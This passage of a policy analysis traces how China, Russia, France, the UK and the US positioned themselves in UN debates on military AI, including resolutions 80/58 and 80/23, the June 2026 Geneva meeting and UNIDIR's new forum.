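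### How far China and Russia agree

China and Russia both want humans to keep control of weapons, and both leave it to each government to decide what that requires. Neither mentioned nuclear weapons in its reply, although both have them. Chile and South Korea, which have none, told the UN that humans must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

China and Russia disagree about "responsible" AI. China has used the word since its 2021 position paper and voted for the resolution that Russia opposed. China also asked the major powers, a group that includes China, to show restraint. Russia made no such request and treated restrictions mainly as something other governments were trying to impose.

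China and Russia differ more on the UN's role. Russia named the forums it would accept and opposed any others, while China named none. China supported the UN in general terms and welcomed "inclusive platforms", which could mean the existing group in Geneva or a new process in the General Assembly. It did not ask for new UN talks, but unlike Russia, it could join them without contradicting its reply.

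## France, the United Kingdom and the dispute over further UN talks

France wanted new UN talks on military AI, which China had neither requested nor ruled out. France's reply, which UNODA printed in the annex, ends with a plan for a "dedicated process" open to every state. The United Kingdom replied on the same day, 11 April 2025, and welcomed UN discussions but did not ask for a new process.

### France's plan

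France, unlike China, gave examples of AI that its forces use or are developing, none of which chooses targets. The Oreille d'or ("golden ear") system sifts large volumes of acoustic data so that operators can concentrate on the important signals. Other software helps train pilots, detects deepfakes, or translates conversations with local people where there is no network. France also said AI could help arms control by detecting secret launches and tracing weapons exports.

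Like the United States, France believes that humanitarian law already applies to military AI, but it wants governments to change how they check compliance. Many governments review whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. France wrote that the review methods need to be adapted to AI, and that a weapon needs another review whenever an innovation or a new component might significantly change its effects. This makes sense for software, because retraining a drone's recognition system on new images may change what the drone attacks without changing how it looks.

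France calls the human role "appropriate human control", meaning that a commander or operator must be able to use their own judgment to check that the software's output fits both the orders and the law. Under this standard, if a program gives an officer forty possible targets, the officer needs enough time and information to reject any of them, and the army needs a formal chain of responsibility for the decision. France did not specify how much checking is enough. It called the matter "a complex issue", because it wanted control "without restricting the capabilities" of the system. These aims can conflict, because much of AI's military value comes from its speed, and checking forty targets properly slows the process.

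France also wanted research programs to stay open-ended, "without overly broad prohibitions being automatically imposed". The argument for this is that the same research can serve different purposes. Sensors that let a drone find landmines, one of France's own examples, might help another drone find soldiers, and a ban on the research would stop both. But a government that has spent ten years developing a weapon will be reluctant to give it up, so rules that apply only to the finished product may come too late. France has a standing Defence Ethics Committee that considers new military technology, but it did not say whether the committee can stop a project.

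France suggested the First Committee as a possible forum for the new talks. Industry, scientists and civil society would take part alongside governments, and France called the participation of states that develop and use military AI "absolutely essential". The talks would center on humanitarian law. Governments would discuss guiding principles, help one another apply them and agree on confidence-building measures. France wanted a single framework to avoid wasted effort, but it also wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to continue its work on autonomous weapons after 2026. The review conference of November 2026 gave the Geneva talks until 2028, which met that request at least in form.

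France also wanted procedural rules that would ensure consensus. The First Committee can decide by majority vote, so France presumably had in mind a body that the committee would set up with its own rules. Like Russia, France wanted rules that the main military powers would accept. A universal process would include the countries that the Geneva group leaves out, but if it required consensus, Russia could block principles there as easily as in Geneva.

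### The United Kingdom's use of existing forums

The British reply discusses the risks at much greater length than the American or French replies. It warns that governments rushing to gain an advantage may use AI in ways that are unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds. Enemies may also poison the data a system depends on, or tamper with its components before delivery. The United Kingdom also worried that governments would misread each other. If a drone crosses a border and even its owner cannot explain why, the other side has little chance of knowing whether someone ordered it to. AI also shortens the time available for decisions, so both governments may have little time to find out.

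Part of the British response describes national policy. The Ministry of Defence has five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it published *Dependable artificial intelligence (AI) in defence*, which tells its staff how to apply them. This resembles the American approach, but the United Kingdom wrote that the risks "require a global response" and did not present its policies as an alternative to international work.

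The United Kingdom describes the human role as "context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" seems a weaker requirement than "control", since a person can be involved in an air strike without controlling it. However, the United Kingdom considers this involvement necessary to meet its obligations under humanitarian law, whereas the United States treats human control as useful guidance on how to comply. The appropriate involvement depends on the system, its surroundings and its use. For instance, a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile might reasonably let a machine fire, while a drone pilot watching a parked truck can usually take longer to decide. The United Kingdom made a firmer promise about its own nuclear weapons, which is to maintain "human political control" of them at all times.

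The United Kingdom, which helped to host the 2024 REAIM summit, praised both the summits and the American-led Political Declaration, while France mentioned neither. This fits their disagreement over forums, in which France wanted something new and the United Kingdom wanted to build on "existing processes", including UN discussions of the Secretary-General's report that focus on "tangible actions". Unlike Russia, the United Kingdom did not argue against a new process.

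The United Kingdom was more ambitious than France about what the talks might produce. Its list of useful measures includes new communication channels, norms of behavior and "arms control agreements that reflect the impact of military AI". The United Kingdom did not explain the last phrase, which could mean treaties that limit AI weapons or just updates to older agreements. Either would probably commit governments to more than the guiding principles France had in mind.

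The British approach was vulnerable because it depended on the existing forums continuing to work. By early 2026 the Political Declaration's meetings had stopped, and the REAIM summits were attracting fewer endorsements.

### Resolution 80/58

In resolution 80/58, the General Assembly arranged a single three-day meeting for 2026 instead of the dedicated process that Guterres and France had asked for. It also requested "a written factual summary", which UNODA would send to the First Committee that autumn. The word "factual" presumably ruled out recommendations.

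The Netherlands and South Korea again introduced the text. The Dutch delegate counted 63 co-sponsors, according to a United Nations transcript, about as many as in 2024. The United States was a co-sponsor in 2024 but voted against the 2025 resolution. The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. China voted in favour, as it had in 2024.

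Few other states followed the United States in opposing the resolution. It received eight more votes in the full Assembly than its predecessor, and the only other new opponents were Burundi and Israel.

The United States' *Explanation of vote* is much blunter than its submission. The Trump administration said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared the resolution would lead to "a global governance regime", which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It welcomed talks with other countries "outside the UN".

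In its submission, the United States opposed only a new regulatory process, so the summary in the Secretary-General's report overstated its objection in June. By November the United States opposed even a meeting, and the summary was by then fairly accurate.

The American explanation is far-fetched as a description of resolution 80/58, because governments could not adopt any rules at the meeting. It is more reasonable as a prediction, since UN talks do tend to grow. The same American statement also covers a resolution on the UN's cybersecurity working group, which has led to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. This is roughly the growth that the United States feared for AI, yet it joined the consensus on that resolution and accepted the new body, with complaints about costs and references to gender. It plans to argue its case there, and could have treated the AI talks in the same way.

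The offer to talk outside the UN would also be more convincing if the United States had kept the Political Declaration's meetings going and endorsed the A Coruña document three months later.

### AI in nuclear command

Mexico brought the First Committee a separate resolution on AI in the systems that governments use to command, control and communicate with their nuclear forces. In adopting it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until nuclear weapons no longer exist. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records a committee vote on 31 October of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, and China abstained. All five took the same positions on 1 December, when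 the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The summary that UNODA printed mentions this commitment and attributes it to "certain nuclear-weapon States". The British vote looks odd because the United Kingdom had already promised something close to what the Assembly demanded, but it is poor evidence that the country wants machines to launch missiles. The three states may have disliked the link to eliminating nuclear weapons, or the idea that the Assembly could make demands about their nuclear forces at all.

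The 2022 commitment is stronger than the pledge in the British reply because it covers both the decision and the information behind it. Klare reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch. A prime minister could keep political control and still order a catastrophic strike because software had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles.

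Every other NATO member abstained in the committee. So did South Korea, although it had told the UN that humans must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The most likely reason is that these countries depend on American nuclear weapons for protection. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* calls the resolution a key platform for further dialogue on human control of these systems. That seems overstated, since none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted for it.

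### Three days in Geneva

The meeting under resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was open to all UN members, regional organizations, the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies. It was the first UN gathering on military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), and the United States was among the countries that did not attend.

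American institutions were still on the program. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, one from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one from the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. Participants also heard about the Maven Smart System, Klare reports, but no American official was there to explain or defend it. The system helped US forces identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026.

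Many participants argued that such systems speed up combat decisions and leave less time for human judgment, which makes unintended escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not reach a consensus. Russia was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures. Klare does not report what China, France or the United Kingdom said.

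Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, proposed that governments use the following months to consider what the General Assembly might do next. The UNODA agenda for Geneva set aside only two hours, on the last afternoon, for next steps. It gave one hour to terminology, including the meaning of "military domain". That was unlikely to satisfy the United Kingdom, which had asked for universally agreed terms, or Russia, which had wanted a definition of AI weapons before any rules.

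Russia had voted against holding the meeting, but it attended and argued its case. The United States did not attend, and so gave up the chance to argue its own. France had said in 2025 that the participation of states that develop and use military AI was essential, and without the United States the meeting did not satisfy that condition.

Talks without the United States may still help governments that buy military AI from others. One session in June covered sales, procurement and taking systems out of service. A defense ministry buying targeting software can refuse to sign a contract until the seller provides test results, regardless of the US position on the UN talks.

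### The forum of October 2026 and the autumn votes

The next UN initiative was a forum on military AI. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), said on 20 October 2026 that the institute would launch it two days later, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The forum is part of a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security that UNIDIR established in the summer. ABC News called it the first international forum for key players to tackle the issue, but three REAIM summits and the June meeting had already addressed it.

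Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, but some of the center's other plans are more concrete. UNIDIR is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies, on the grounds that their design decisions help determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate lawfully. It is also starting work on the misuse of AI by armed groups, which Geiss said already use it for planning and logistics.

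Geiss said that all five permanent members of the Security Council have helped to fund the center. They include the United States, which had promised to reject UN efforts to control AI, and Russia, which had opposed new forums. Both probably saw little risk in paying for a research institute, because it cannot adopt rules or put a resolution to a vote. For the same reason, the center cannot replace the process France wanted.

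Autonomous weapons also came back to the General Assembly that autumn, and 163 states supported a new resolution on them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Stop Killer Robots recorded that the 2025 version had passed the First Committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It then passed the full Assembly by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations reported that Russia and the United States voted against it in the full Assembly and China abstained. Support for rules on these weapons is broad and steady, but it does not include the three largest military powers.

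It is unclear whether the First Committee also voted on a new resolution about the wider military uses of AI. Without one, the June meeting would have no official successor, and UNIDIR's forum would be one of the few places at the UN where governments could discuss military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.
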